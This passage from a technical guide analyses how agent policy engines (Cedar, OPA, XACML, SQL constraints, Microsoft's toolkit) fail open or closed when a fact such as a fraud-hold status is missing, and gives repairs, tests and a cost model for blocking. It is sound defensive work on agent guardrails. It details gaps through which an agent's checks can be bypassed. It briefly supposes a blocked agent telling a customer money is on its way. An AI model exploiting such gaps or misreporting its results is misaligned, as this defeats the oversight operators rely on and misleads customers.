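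Exact verdicts are also hard to compute here. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so no method is known to be fast in every case, according to *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018). The paper describes a faster calculation that combines the parts of a rule much as Kleene's tables do, and likewise fails to recognise rules that are always true or always false. Developers can instead build the monitor in advance, so that each check during the run is quick. In the worst case, the monitor's size is doubly exponential in the length of the rule, according to *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025). Short rules avoid this problem. A monitor for the email rule needs only three states: one for before the agent reads a confidential file, one for afterwards and one for a violation.

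A monitor may also be unable to reach a verdict because it sees only some of the events. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define a monitor that returns true or false only if the events it has observed establish that verdict. Otherwise it returns "?", whether or not later events could settle the question. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) separates these cases with further verdicts, including one for a rule that no continuation can show to be satisfied or violated. Suppose a shop requires an employee to answer a customer before the agent closes the ticket. The employee may have answered by phone, but the shop keeps no record of calls. Once the agent has closed the ticket, no later event in the log can establish whether it broke the rule. A monitor with this extra verdict can stop waiting and refer the case to someone who can ask the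 employee.

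## How policy engines turn a missing answer into allow or deny

Kleene's tables leave the $180 refund unknown while the fraud service is silent, but the enforcement point has to either release the refund or hold it. Each policy engine has its own way of converting the unknown into a decision. Suppose the order is 30 days old, the fraud service has timed out, and the shop's interceptor has left the hold status out of the record. The engine receives only this:

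```json
{ "amount": 180, "order_age_days": 30 }
```

### Cedar skips a rule that fails

The shop's three rules look like this in Cedar:

```cedar
// R1: refunds up to $500
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 500 };

// R2: no refunds to accounts on fraud hold
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.on_hold == true };

// R3: no refunds more than 90 days after the order
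forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.order_age_days > 90 };
```

Cedar's documentation sets out how the engine reaches a decision. For this refund, the steps are:

1. The engine checks whether each rule covers this principal, action and resource. All three do.
2. It evaluates the conditions. R1 comes out true and R3 false. R2 reads a field that does not exist, so its evaluation stops with an error.
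3. It looks for a forbid that came out true, which would mean a denial. There is none.
4. It looks for a permit that came out true. R1 did, so the decision is Allow.

The refund goes ahead. The engine's reply lists R1 as the rule that determined the decision and R2's error separately in the diagnostics. If the enforcement point reads only the decision, this refund looks the same as one to an account the fraud service has cleared.

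Cedar's developers call this behaviour "skip on error". It fails open when the skipped rule is a prohibition and fails closed when it is a permission. If the amount were missing instead, the engine would skip R1, no permission would be left, and default deny would block the refund.

The code for version 4.11.0 of Cedar confirms this. Its list of error-handling modes has one entry, Skip, and a comment notes that the developers debated others. One test adds four rules in turn and checks the decision after each:

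| Rule added | Expected decision |
|---|---|
| A permit for everything | Allow |
| A permit that reads a missing field | Allow |
| A forbid that reads a missing field | Allow |
| A forbid for everything | Deny |

Cedar also has an optional partial evaluation feature, which lets an application mark a value as unknown instead of leaving it out. The engine then keeps the undecided part of the rule until the application supplies the value. In one test, a permit rule covers every request and a forbid rule depends on an unknown value. Supplying "false" gives Allow and supplying "true" gives Deny, so an application could try both and find that the decision depends on the missing value. But the application has to use the functions written for partial evaluation. Another test passes an unknown value to the ordinary decision function, with a similar pair of rules, and expects Allow.

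### AgentCore and Redpanda, which build on Cedar

Products that use Cedar's language may not all behave as Cedar does. AWS now has developers write AgentCore policies in Dogwood, an open-source language that it describes as compatible with Cedar, which suggests that AgentCore would skip R2 too. However, when Jinno's guardrail rule lacked an attribute, the gateway refused the requests, so AgentCore does not skip every rule that fails. A shop that uses AgentCore should test its gateway with a refund that lacks the hold status before relying on either behaviour.

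The shop also has to get the status into the record. In AWS's AgentCore, rules can read the tool's declared input parameters, each of which has a type. The shop could declare the hold status as an optional parameter of the refund tool and have its interceptor fill it in. The interceptor must overwrite or delete any value already there, because the model can also fill in the tool's parameters.

Redpanda's platform for running agents uses Cedar's language for its access policies, a preview feature, but handles errors differently. According to Redpanda's *Manage Access Policies* (2026), the platform denies a request if a forbid policy hits an error, so R2 as written above would block the $180 refund.

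This makes a badly written prohibition much more disruptive. Redpanda describes a rule that forbids read access to agents with a certain export-control tag. If the rule reads the tag without first checking that it exists, it fails on every agent without the tag, and the platform blocks access to all of them. Redpanda's validator rejects such a rule when an administrator tries to save it.

### Open Policy Agent treats the missing fact as no match

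Rules for Open Policy Agent (OPA) are in a language called Rego. Here is one way to write the shop's policy:

```rego
package refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.amount <= 500
    not deny
}

deny if input.on_hold == true
deny if input.order_age_days > 90
```

The refund goes through again, but by another route:

1. The field `input.on_hold` does not exist, so its value is "undefined". A comparison with an undefined value is also undefined.
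2. The first deny rule therefore does not fire. The second doesn't fire either, because 30 is less than 90.
3. No deny rule has fired, so `deny` itself is undefined, and Rego treats `not deny` as true.
4. The amount is within the limit, so `allow` is true.

The first line of the policy, `default allow := false`, does not prevent this, because OPA uses the default only when no allow rule succeeds, and here one does.

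When a field is missing, Cedar returns an error that someone could find later. OPA reports no error, because Rego treats a missing field as undefined. By default, OPA also treats most failures in its built-in functions as undefined, such as when a date string does not parse. An operator can turn on a strict mode that stops the evaluation on such failures, but it makes no difference to this refund because a missing field doesn't count as a failure.

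Whether a field is missing can depend on a setting outside the rule. Affinidi's *OPA policies reference* describes an agent gateway that evaluates OPA policies. The gateway can fetch information about the target agent, query a registry of trusted agents, and pass the results to the policy as `input.agent`. This option is off by default because it adds latency. A sample input in Affinidi's *OPA policy input reference* includes a `trust_verification` field in `input.agent`. If a developer wrote a rule to deny agents that failed verification but left the option off, the field would be missing and the rule would never fire.

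AI Agent Assembly, a smaller project, makes the same choice as OPA. If a deny condition refers to a value that the engine can't find, the condition does not fire. So if the refund tool is allowed and R2 is a deny condition, the refund runs when the value R2 needs is missing. The project's *Protection and enforcement* describes this as a deliberate rule for individual clauses, separate from the system's general policy of failing closed. For example, the engine denies every action if no policy has been loaded, and it redacts any text field that is too large to scan for passwords.

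### XACML returns "Indeterminate"

XACML is an older standard for access rules, written in XML. Its engine has four possible decisions: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (no rule applied) and Indeterminate (the engine could not decide). A rule that combines others under "deny-overrides" lets any definite denial win. Version 3.0 handles the $180 refund like this:

1. R1's condition is true, so R1 returns Permit.
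2. R2 needs the hold status. The policy marks this attribute as one that must be present, so R2 returns Indeterminate. The engine also records that R2 could only ever have produced a Deny.
3. R3's condition is false, so R3 returns NotApplicable.
4. No rule has returned Deny, but one might have done so with the missing fact. The engine combines this possible Deny with R1's Permit and returns Indeterminate.

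The reply can include a missing-attribute status code and name the attribute, so the enforcement point can try to fetch the hold status and request another decision.

When a policy engine can't evaluate a rule, it may return Indeterminate instead of Permit or Deny. The outcome then depends on how the developer built the enforcement point, the component that allows or blocks the action. The XACML standard defines a deny-biased enforcement point, which allows an action only on an explicit Permit, and a permit-biased one, which blocks an action only on an explicit Deny. If the action is a refund, the deny-biased one blocks it and the permit-biased one lets it through. XACML also defines a base enforcement point but doesn't specify what it should do on Indeterminate.

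XACML distinguishes more cases than Kleene's tables do, but it sometimes reaches no decision where they would. For the $700 refund, R1 is not applicable and R2 is indeterminate, so no permission could apply. The engine still returns Indeterminate, because XACML leaves default deny to the enforcement point or to an extra rule. For the $180 refund on day 120, R3 returns Deny and the missing status makes no difference.

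Two policy settings can turn a missing answer into Permit before the decision reaches the enforcement point. The first is how the policy combines rules. Under "permit-unless-deny", the engine returns Permit unless some rule returns a definite Deny, so it ignores R2's Indeterminate and allows the refund. The second is whether the policy requires the hold status to be present. If it doesn't, the engine replaces the missing value with an empty list. A condition that checks whether the list contains "hold" is then false, and R1's Permit stands. In both cases, even a deny-biased enforcement point lets the refund through.

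### SQL accepts the row and then cannot find it

A shop could also enforce its rules in a database, by having the agent add each refund to a table that a payment program reads. This table has a constraint for each rule:

```sql
CREATE TABLE refunds (
  order_id       integer,
  amount         numeric CHECK (amount <= 500),
  on_hold        boolean CHECK (on_hold = FALSE),
  order_age_days integer CHECK (order_age_days <= 90)
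);

INSERT INTO refunds VALUES (12345, 180, NULL, 30);
```

The database accepts this row. The hold status is NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value, so comparing it with FALSE gives UNKNOWN. A CHECK constraint rejects a row only if the condition is false, so UNKNOWN passes.

Now suppose the payment program looks for refunds to pay:

```sql
SELECT * FROM refunds WHERE on_hold = FALSE;
```

This query does not return order 12345, because a WHERE clause keeps a row only if the condition is true, and here the condition is UNKNOWN. The query therefore fails closed, although the constraint fails open with the same condition and row.

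The query is only safe because it searches for accounts that are clear. A developer could instead search for a hold and pay if the search finds nothing:

```sql
SELECT NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM accounts WHERE id = 77 AND on_hold = TRUE
) AS may_refund;
```

If account 77 has a NULL status, the inner query excludes it and finds no hold, so `may_refund` is true. `may_refund` would also be true if the table were empty because last night's import had failed.

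### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft's ADR 0013, a design record from April 2026, requires the engine to deny an action whenever policy evaluation produces an error. This applies in every mode, and Microsoft provides no setting to change it. A shop that read only this record might expect the engine to block the $180 refund.

The draft specification that Microsoft published five weeks later shows why it would not. Under the draft, a condition on a missing field must come out false, and the missing field must not cause an error. The strict rule about errors therefore never applies. Here are the shop's rules in the toolkit's format:

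```yaml
rules:
  - name: fraud-hold
    condition: {field: on_hold, operator: eq, value: true}
    action: deny
    priority: 300
  - name: old-order
    condition: {field: order_age_days, operator: gt, value: 90}
    action: deny
    priority: 200
  - name: small-refund
    condition: {field: amount, operator: lte, value: 500}
    action: allow
    priority: 100
defaults:
  action: deny
```

The engine tests the rules from the highest priority to the lowest and stops at the first match. The first condition is false because the field is missing, the second is false because the order is recent, and the third is true, so the refund runs.

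Under the draft, every condition on a missing field is false, whatever the operator. Changing the first condition to "on_hold is not equal to false" therefore doesn't fix the problem, even though a missing value is not equal to false.

The format makes a complete fix difficult because each rule tests one field and the first match decides. If an allow rule matches on the amount, the engine would still allow the refund with every other field missing, since no earlier rule about those fields could match. A single list of rules can therefore require only one field to be present before it allows a refund. The shop could make that field the hold status, by denying amounts above $500 and then allowing only when `on_hold` equals false. These rules would not catch a missing amount, but a refund call without one should be rare. Alternatively, the shop's own code could test all three facts and put the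 result in the record as a single field, such as `refund_cleared`.

The example sets the default action to deny. If a developer leaves that line out, the draft allows any action that no rule matches. The draft also requires an engine with no policy loaded to allow everything, so a shop that forgot to load its policy file would get no error, and its agent would have no limits on refunds.

The draft also has two requirements for outside policy engines that are hard to reconcile. The toolkit can query OPA or Cedar when none of its own rules match. If an engine returns a result marked as an error, the toolkit must try the next one, and if all of them fail, it must apply the default action, which may be to allow. Elsewhere, the draft requires the toolkit to deny the action if it has an error communicating with an engine. Perhaps Microsoft means to separate an error that the engine reports from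 an exception that interrupts the evaluation. The result of a timeout would then depend on the code that connects the toolkit to the engine. If that code catches the timeout and returns an error result, the default action applies, but if it lets the exception through, the toolkit denies the action.

The draft also leaves a gap for rules stored in folders. When an action names a file path outside the configured root folder, the engine must load no policies, so that an attacker cannot choose which ones apply. The engine must then take its default action from the last policy loaded, but no policy has been loaded. In the draft's simpler mode, an engine with no policies defaults to "allow", and an implementer could easily apply that default here.

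### The toolkit's newer policy layer

The May draft may not describe what a current installation does. Microsoft has since announced that the next version of the toolkit will adopt the Agent Control Specification as its policy language. The first alpha of the Python package, 5.0.0a1, came out on June 2, according to PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* labels the new layer a public preview that may still change.

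Under Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the runtime returns a denial with a reserved error code whenever it fails. ACS lists Rego and Cedar among its rule languages, so those languages probably determine what happens when a field inside a rule is missing. If so, a Rego deny rule that reads a missing hold status would not fire, and the runtime would pass on an ordinary allow because it had no failure to report.

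Where the lookup happens could also change the outcome. The program that runs the agent sends the new layer a snapshot of all the facts it has. The layer can also call outside services through components called annotators, and Microsoft says it must fail closed when it can't gather this evidence. If an annotator queries the fraud service and the call fails, the layer should block the refund. If the shop's own program makes the query, gets no reply and leaves the status out of the snapshot, the refund may run.

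Microsoft's *agt-policies*, the documentation for the Python package, describes a bridge that translates version 4 policies into Rego and deliberately keeps their meaning, so an empty list of allowed tools still allows every tool. A malformed spending counter, an approval request that times out, and a set of rules not attached to any point in the agent's loop all lead to a denial. The documentation doesn't make clear how the bridge treats a missing field, so a team that upgrades should test this with its own rules.

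The new layer gives the shop a better option because its rules can return "escalate". A rule could check whether the hold status is present and escalate the refund if the status is missing. If no approval system exists, an escalated action stays blocked.

### The same refund in each engine

| Engine | What happens to R2 | Does the refund run? |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Error, so the engine skips it | Yes, with an error in the diagnostics |
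| Redpanda | Error | No |
| OPA, with the deny rules above | Undefined, so it does not fire | Yes, with no error |
| AI Agent Assembly | Does not fire | Yes, if the tool is allowed |
| XACML, deny-overrides, deny-biased enforcement | Indeterminate | No |
| XACML, deny-overrides, permit-biased enforcement | Indeterminate | Yes |
| XACML, permit-unless-deny | Indeterminate, which the engine ignores | Yes |
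| SQL, CHECK constraint | UNKNOWN, which passes | The database accepts it |
| SQL, WHERE clause | UNKNOWN, which drops the row | The query leaves it out |
| Microsoft's draft of May 2026 | False | Yes, with no error |

An engine can fail closed when it crashes but fail open when a fact is missing. Microsoft's draft and AI Agent Assembly both do this, yet describe their engines as failing closed. A buyer who asks only whether a checker "fails closed" may get a truthful yes that doesn't cover missing facts, such as the fraud hold.

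A missing value mostly weakens prohibitions, because a prohibition blocks an action only when its condition is true. Negation can cause the same problem in a permission. In Rego, a permission that contains `not input.on_hold` succeeds when `on_hold` is missing. A Cedar permission with `unless { context.on_hold == true }` does not apply in that case, because Cedar skips any permission whose condition causes an error.

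### Requiring proof that the account is clear

The simplest repair is a precondition of the kind that Yu and colleagues' compiler prefers: the permission requires that the account is known to be clear. In Rego, the whole policy becomes shorter:

```rego
package refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.amount <= 500
    input.on_hold == false
    input.order_age_days <= 90
}
```

If any of the three fields is missing, its line is undefined, the rule does not succeed, and the default blocks the refund. In Cedar, the permission also tests that the field exists before reading it:

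```cedar
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when {
  context.amount <= 500 &&
  context has on_hold && context.on_hold == false
};
```

This protects refunds only as long as no other permission covers them. If someone later adds a rule that lets managers approve refunds of any size and forgets the hold status, a manager's refund will run while the fraud service is down. The shop can guard against this with a prohibition that applies unless the account is clear:

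```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
unless { context has on_hold && context.on_hold == false };
```

When the status is missing, the expression in braces is false, so the prohibition applies and overrides every permission. Redpanda recommends the same pattern for blocking all reads of an agent until someone tags it as public.

The prohibition can also fail when a number arrives as text. Suppose the shop rewrites R3 to forbid refunds unless the order's age is present and at most 90 days. If the age arrives as the text "120", comparing it with a number causes an error, so Cedar skips the prohibition and the refund runs. If the same comparison were in the only permission, Cedar would skip that permission and block the refund. It makes sense to check an important fact in both a permission and a prohibition.

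In a database, the equivalent repair is to declare the column NOT NULL, which rejects a missing status. PostgreSQL also accepts `CHECK (on_hold IS FALSE)`. Unlike `= FALSE`, `IS FALSE` never returns UNKNOWN, so a NULL fails the check.

Requiring proof works only if the source distinguishes "false" from "missing". Redpanda's platform drops any true-or-false field whose value is false, so a condition that requires the field to exist and equal false can never be met. If the shop's fraud service did the same, the repaired permission would block every refund. The service should then always include a word such as "clear" or "hold" instead of a true-or-false value.

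### Testing that a field exists

Cedar's validator flags any rule that reads an optional field without first checking that it exists. The documentation's fix is to put a `has` test in front, which gives this version of R2:

```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context has on_hold && context.on_hold == true };
```

This rule passes validation and never causes an error, but it still lets the refund through. When the status is missing, the `has` test is false, so the prohibition doesn't apply. The original R2 at least left an error in the diagnostics, and this version removes it. Here are the possible forms when the status is missing. All of them give the same decision when it is known, as long as the other rules permit the refund:

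| Form of the check | Decision if the status is missing | Error in the diagnostics? |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid when `on_hold` is true | Allow | Yes |
| Forbid when `on_hold` exists and is true | Allow | No |
| Forbid unless `on_hold` exists and is false | Deny | No |
| Permit only when `on_hold` is false | Deny | Yes |
| Permit only when `on_hold` exists and is false | Deny | No |

One Cloud Please uses the third form to repair its rule about the administrators' endpoint. The new rule forbids connections unless the field exists and is true. However, the printed version no longer names the endpoint, so anyone who copied it would block every connection from outside the administrators' network, not just those to that endpoint.

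### Validating the requests as well as the rules

A schema for the shop's refunds could look like this, where the question mark makes a field optional:

```cedarschema
entity User;
entity Gateway;

action refund appliesTo {
  principal: [User],
  resource: [Gateway],
  context: {
    amount: Long,
    order_age_days: Long,
    on_hold?: Bool
  }
};
```

With this schema, the validator rejects the original R2, and a developer has to decide what a missing status should mean. If the developer removes the question mark, `on_hold` becomes required and R2 passes. But the validator's guarantee that rules will not fail covers only requests that match the schema. During an outage, the shop's interceptor would still leave the field out, so R2 would fail and Cedar would skip it.

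The enforcement point must therefore also check each request against the schema and block the action if the request does not match. Cedar's library can do this when the application builds the request. The check would also catch an order age that arrives as text.

Jinno's command for adding a guardrail rule to AgentCore includes an option that ignores every finding from the validator. This may be reasonable in an experiment, but a team that copies the command into production loses the warning about optional fields.

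### Refusing an allow that comes with an error

The enforcement point can also read Cedar's diagnostics. One Cloud Please suggests overriding an allow if the reply contains any errors, which takes one line of code:

```python
def may_run(reply):
    return reply.decision == "Allow" and not reply.errors
```

This would block the $180 refund under the original three rules. It would also block some refunds needlessly. Suppose the shop has a second permission, for Platinum customers, that fails because the customer's tier is missing. R1 already allows the refund, and another permission could not change that whether it came out true or false. Only a broken prohibition can make an allow wrong, so the enforcement point can limit the override to those:

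```python
def may_run(reply, prohibitions):
    broken = {error.policy_id for error in reply.errors}
    return reply.decision == "Allow" and not (broken & prohibitions)
```

Here `prohibitions` is the set of identifiers for the shop's forbid rules. With this change, plain Cedar treats errors in prohibitions much as Redpanda does. One broken prohibition can now block every action it covers, the risk that led Cedar's designers to skip rules that fail with an error.

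If the only permission that could cover an action fails with an error, the engine returns Deny, even though the rules might have allowed the action if the missing fact had been available. The enforcement point should record this Deny as a failed evaluation rather than a refusal, so that it can retry the lookup or escalate.

OPA's undefined values, conditions that Microsoft's draft counts as false, and the Cedar prohibition with a `has` test produce no errors, so reading the diagnostics does not help in these cases.

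### Deleting facts to find the gaps

A test can find these silent cases in any engine. It follows from Crampton and Morisset's requirement that hiding a fact must never turn a denial into an allow. The developer collects requests that the rules should deny, deletes one field at a time, and checks that the checker never allows the result:

```python
for request in denied_requests:
    for field in request:
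        partial = {k: v for k, v in request.items() if k != field}
        assert decide(partial) != "allow", f"fails open without {field}"
```

For the shop, one such request is a $180 refund to an account on hold. R2 blocks it when all the facts are present. When the test deletes the hold status, the original rules allow the refund in Cedar, OPA and the format of Microsoft's draft, so the test fails and reports the missing field. `decide` should call the whole checker, including the enforcement point, because a deny-biased enforcement point or an override on errors can change the outcome.

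The same loop finds any other prohibition that a missing fact disables. If the shop tests a $180 refund on day 120, deleting the order's age disables R3 in the same three engines. The developer should also run the loop on requests with several facts missing. For a record with ten fields, a program can test every combination of missing fields before each release.

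## Whether a missing answer should block: the arguments, the standards and the law

When the shop deletes the hold status from a test request, it finds that its rules would pay the $180 refund anyway. This doesn't settle whether the shop should change the rules, because blocking has drawbacks too. For some actions, such as sounding an alarm, waiting is more dangerous than acting.

### Why blocking is the usual advice

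In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. Under one of them, fail-safe defaults, designers specify when to grant access, and the system refuses it in all other cases. They credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

Their argument is about which mistakes people notice. If a developer gets a permission wrong, the system usually refuses someone who should have access, and that person complains. If the developer gets a prohibition wrong, the system usually admits someone it should have refused, and the mistake may go unnoticed in normal use.

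Strictly, this principle covers default deny and not a rule that stops with an error, but the same reasoning applies. If the checker blocks an honest customer's refund, the customer will probably write in again, but a fraudster who receives $180 by mistake will not.

The reasoning is weaker for agents, because a blocked agent may not complain to anyone. It might try another tool, give up, or tell the customer that the money is on its way. Blocking therefore exposes a fault only if the checker reports it to a person. Microsoft's design record that requires denial on errors also requires the engine to log each error with a snapshot of the request and mark the audit entry as an error.

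Microsoft's main reason for blocking is that an attacker can cause errors on purpose, by adding malformed fields to a request or exhausting the engine's resources. If errors let actions through, this would switch off every rule at once. Agents make such attacks easier because text planted in an email can influence the arguments of a tool call.

Some attackers can wait for an error instead of causing one. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an intruder who finds a mechanism too strong to attack directly and waits for an accidental hardware failure. If the shop pays refunds while the fraud service is down, a fraudster only has to keep trying until the next outage.

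Microsoft also argues that if every error leads to a denial, operators can trust that an allowed action has passed its rules. This holds only if the engine treats a missing fact as an error, which Microsoft's later draft does not require.

Blocking also leaves more options open. The shop can pay a blocked refund an hour later, but it usually can't recover money from a fraudster, and it can't unsend an email. This advantage disappears when the action has a deadline. If the checker holds a bid until after the auction has closed, the chance to bid is permanently lost.

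### One faulty rule among 101

Cedar's designers raise the strongest engineering objection to blocking. They considered denying any request on which a rule hits an error, but rejected the idea because an application that works with 100 rules might start refusing everything when someone adds a faulty 101st. Cedar skips the faulty rule instead.

Cedar's design limits this danger. The engine evaluates a rule's condition only for requests that the rule covers, and testing for coverage can never cause an error. If the 101st rule covers only refunds, a mistake in its condition can block refunds but can't affect an agent that wants to read a file. Such a mistake can block every request only if the rule covers every request.

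A developer can reduce the risk further by validating rules before deployment and blocking only on errors in prohibitions. Neither step helps when a service outage removes a fact that requests used to include. But the designers' example of a newly added bad rule doesn't apply to that case, because the rules are sound.

In its record, Microsoft accepts that an invalid text pattern will block legitimate actions until someone fixes it, which Cedar's designers wanted to avoid. Microsoft treats the blocking as useful pressure to fix the pattern quickly. That is reasonable if the team is watching when it deploys the rule, but less reassuring if the pattern first fails overnight on an input nobody had tested.

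Both companies made one choice for every rule, but an engine can also leave the choice to whoever writes each policy. *Failure policy* documents an engine in which a policy set to "Fail" denies the request if the policy breaks, while one set to "Ignore" lets the request continue. The default is "Fail". With this kind of engine, the shop could block when its fraud rule breaks and carry on when a rule about the tone of emails breaks.

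Some missing facts affect nearly every rule. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* describes a checker that denies all tool calls if it can't identify the user. That is severe, but permissions mostly depend on who the user is, so the checker would have little basis for allowing any call.

### The cost of refused work

Even rare false blocks add up over a long task, and an attacker may also want actions to be blocked. Saltzer and Schroeder list three kinds of security violation: releasing information without authority, modifying it without authority, and preventing authorised people from using it. Someone who wants to hurt the shop could overload the fraud service and stop every refund. Microsoft's record covers attackers who want to get past the rules, but not those who want the rules to block everyone. So the risk of attack favours blocking only if the shop has more to fear from theft than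 from disruption.

Blocking may also lead people to turn the checker off. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is that protection must be easy enough for users to apply routinely. If an agent stalls every morning because a lookup is slow, its operators may switch the checker to a mode that only logs decisions. They would then lose protection even on days when every lookup works.

These points don't mean that the checker should let an action run when a fact is missing. It can block fewer actions by first testing whether the missing fact could change the decision, then trying the lookup again. It could also reuse an earlier answer, such as the account's status from that morning. Saltzer and Schroeder advise scepticism about reusing answers, because the system has to update remembered results whenever someone's authority changes. The checker can't receive these updates during an outage,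 so the remembered status becomes less reliable the longer the outage lasts.

A shop could instead let the refund run, record it, and check the account once the fraud service is back. Saltzer and Schroeder call this approach "compromise recording". They found that computer systems rarely used it, because a breach may go undiscovered and a clever attacker can erase the traces. The shop would know which refunds to recheck, so it could easily find any bad ones as long as the agent couldn't edit the list, but getting the money back would be harder.

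### When doing nothing causes the harm

The argument for blocking assumes that delaying an action does no serious harm. That is true of most refunds but not of a fire alarm or a command that shuts down an overheating machine. If a rule about who may trigger the shutdown can't be evaluated because a staff directory is offline, blocking leaves the machine running.

Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a store's emergency exit, which has an alarm. The door stops people from entering but lets those inside leave in an emergency, because the danger is different in each direction.

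A developer can treat an agent's actions the same way, choosing a default for each action according to what happens if it doesn't run. The shutdown command should depend on as few outside facts as possible, perhaps none. But then anyone who can plant text in the agent's input might trigger the shutdown. If the developer decides that an unnecessary shutdown isn't tolerable, a second independent sensor is a better safeguard than a rule that relies on the staff directory.

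An exception like this is compatible with Saltzer and Schroeder's advice, because they describe their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that breaks one needs a careful review to confirm that the danger has been dealt with or doesn't matter.

### Weighing the two mistakes

All these arguments are about how likely two mistakes are and how bad each would be, so a developer can compare them with simple arithmetic. Let p be the chance that the unanswered rule would forbid the action, h the harm if a forbidden action runs, and b the loss if the checker blocks an allowed one.

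| Choice | Loss if the rule would forbid the action | Loss if the rule would allow it | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the action | h | 0 | p × h |
| Block the action | 0 | b | (1 − p) × b |

Blocking is better when p × h is greater than (1 − p) × b. Rearranging this gives the rule:

Block when p > b / (b + h).

Suppose that wrongly blocking the shop's refund costs $5 in staff time and annoyance, and that paying a fraudster costs the full $180. The limit is then 5 / 185, or about 2.7%, so the shop should block the refund if the chance that the account is on hold is higher than that.

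Now suppose an agent in a food warehouse detects that a freezer is warming up and proposes a $200 emergency visit from an engineer. A rule forbids such visits once the month's repair budget is spent, but the accounts system is down. If the checker allows the visit and it turns out to be over budget, the company has spent $200 it didn't want to spend. If the checker blocks a visit that was within budget, $10,000 of food spoils. The limit is 10,000 / 10,200, or 98%, so the checker should allow the visit unless the budget is almost certainly spent.

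The limit depends only on the ratio of b to h, so rough estimates are often enough. If an agent proposes deleting old backups, a needless delay might cost $50 in storage and a wrong deletion $500,000, which puts the limit at about 0.01%. Nobody can estimate p that precisely, but this doesn't matter, because the deletion would be justified only if it were almost certain to be right.

For the refund, if one account in 500 is on hold, p is 0.2%, far below 2.7%. Paying would cost the shop 36 cents on average and blocking would cost $4.99, so on these numbers the shop should fail open.

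A short wait can reverse this. If holding the refund for two minutes costs only 20 cents in goodwill and the fraud service will probably be back by then, the limit falls to 0.11% and the shop should hold it. If the service is still down after two minutes, the shop has to make the original choice again. Without the wait, if the shop could recover half of what it paid to fraudsters, h would be $90 and the limit would rise to 5.3%.

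The formula also treats a loss of $500,000 as 1,000 times as bad as a loss of $500. If the larger loss would bankrupt a small company, that company should enter a much higher figure for h.

### How attackers and outages change the numbers

The figure of one account in 500 describes all customers on an ordinary day. The shop needs the share of accounts on hold among refunds for which the fraud service returned no answer, which could be quite different. The service might, for example, be slow on accounts with a long record of disputes. If lookups failed about 14 times as often for accounts on hold as for other accounts, p would rise from 0.2% to just over 2.7%, and the shop should block.

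Attackers can raise p much more quickly. Suppose 1,000 customers request a $180 refund during an outage and two of them have accounts on hold. Fraudsters who know about the outage then send 26 more requests from accounts on hold. The rules would now forbid 28 of the 1,026 requests, or 2.73%. Paying all the requests would lose $5,040, while blocking them all would lose $4,990.

If the shop had been known for blocking requests during outages, those 26 requests might never have come. Because p depends partly on the shop's own policy, it is hard to measure. A shop that has always failed closed could find hardly any fraud in its outage records and decide that it is safe to fail open. It might then get fraudulent requests during the next outage. The developer should estimate what p will be once outsiders have learned what the checker does during an outage.

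A cap limits how much the shop can lose by paying refunds it couldn't check. The shop could pay such refunds until they total $2,000 in one outage, then block the rest. The running total must not depend on the service that failed, or the cap can't be checked either.

Blocking many actions at once raises b. A few delayed refunds might cost $5 each, but 1,000 in one afternoon could overwhelm the support team and lead customers to dispute the charges with their banks. If the average cost rose to $40, the limit would be 18%. The shop's estimate for a single refund would then be too low for an outage, when most unanswered refunds are likely to occur. An attacker who wants disruption could raise the cost further by causing the outage at the busiest time of year.

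These two effects oppose each other, and I don't think either is always larger. For actions that send money or data to a stranger, the effect on p probably matters more, because an attacker can repeat the request for as long as the outage lasts. For internal work that an attacker can't profit from, such as restocking shelves, the harm from stopping everything is likely to matter more.

### When a person's answer is worth its price

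The checker can also pass the action to a person. Let c be the cost of asking and e the chance that the person gives the wrong answer. If e is the same for actions the rules would allow and those they would forbid, the expected loss from asking is:

c + e × (p × h + (1 − p) × b).

Here are four examples in which asking costs $10 and the person is wrong 2% of the time. The values of p are illustrative:

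| Proposed action | p | b | h | Run | Block | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a customer | 0.2% | $5 | $180 | **$0.36** | $4.99 | $10.11 |
| Call an engineer to the freezer | 50% | $10,000 | $200 | **$100** | $5,000 | $112 |
| Pay a supplier's invoice to a new bank account | 5% | $2,000 | $20,000 | $1,000 | $1,900 | **$68** |
| Delete old backups | 1% | $50 | $500,000 | $5,000 | **$49.50** | $110.99 |

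Asking is by far the best choice for the invoice, because either mistake would be expensive. For the refund, a $10 review would cost more than it could save, whatever the value of p. Even a perfect answer can save no more than the expected loss from the cheaper of the other two options. That loss is greatest when p is exactly at the limit, where both options have an expected loss of b × h / (b + h), or $4.86 for the refund.

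In the backups example, whether to ask a person depends on how accurate that person is. Asking a perfect reviewer would cost $10, compared with $49.50 for blocking. But a reviewer who wrongly approves one forbidden deletion in 50 adds about $100 to the expected loss. Asking is worthwhile only if the reviewer wrongly approves less than 0.8% of forbidden deletions. It can therefore be safer to block without asking anyone when mistakes are rare but disastrous.

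The table leaves out the harm caused by waiting for a reply. If the engineer can save the food only by arriving within the hour, a manager who takes two hours to answer has effectively blocked the visit. In an outage that sends hundreds of requests to the same manager, c and e would both rise.

### Duties that bind

A legal duty can override this arithmetic. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue of safeguards that US federal agencies must apply to their systems. Private companies can adopt it voluntarily or may be required to by contract. Three of its controls are relevant to a checker that can't reach a decision.

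SC-24, "Fail in Known State", comes closest. myctrl.tools' *SC-24 Fail In Known State* reproduces its text and places it in the "high" baseline, the set of controls for systems where a failure would do the most harm. Most of the control consists of blanks for the organisation to fill in with the failures it has in mind, the components concerned, the state the system should fail to, and the information it must preserve.

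A federal agency with a refund agent could fill in the blanks like this:

| Blank | Strict version | Lenient version |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The fraud service does not reply | The fraud service does not reply |
| Component | The refund gateway | The refund gateway |
| Known state | No refunds run | Refunds up to $50 run |
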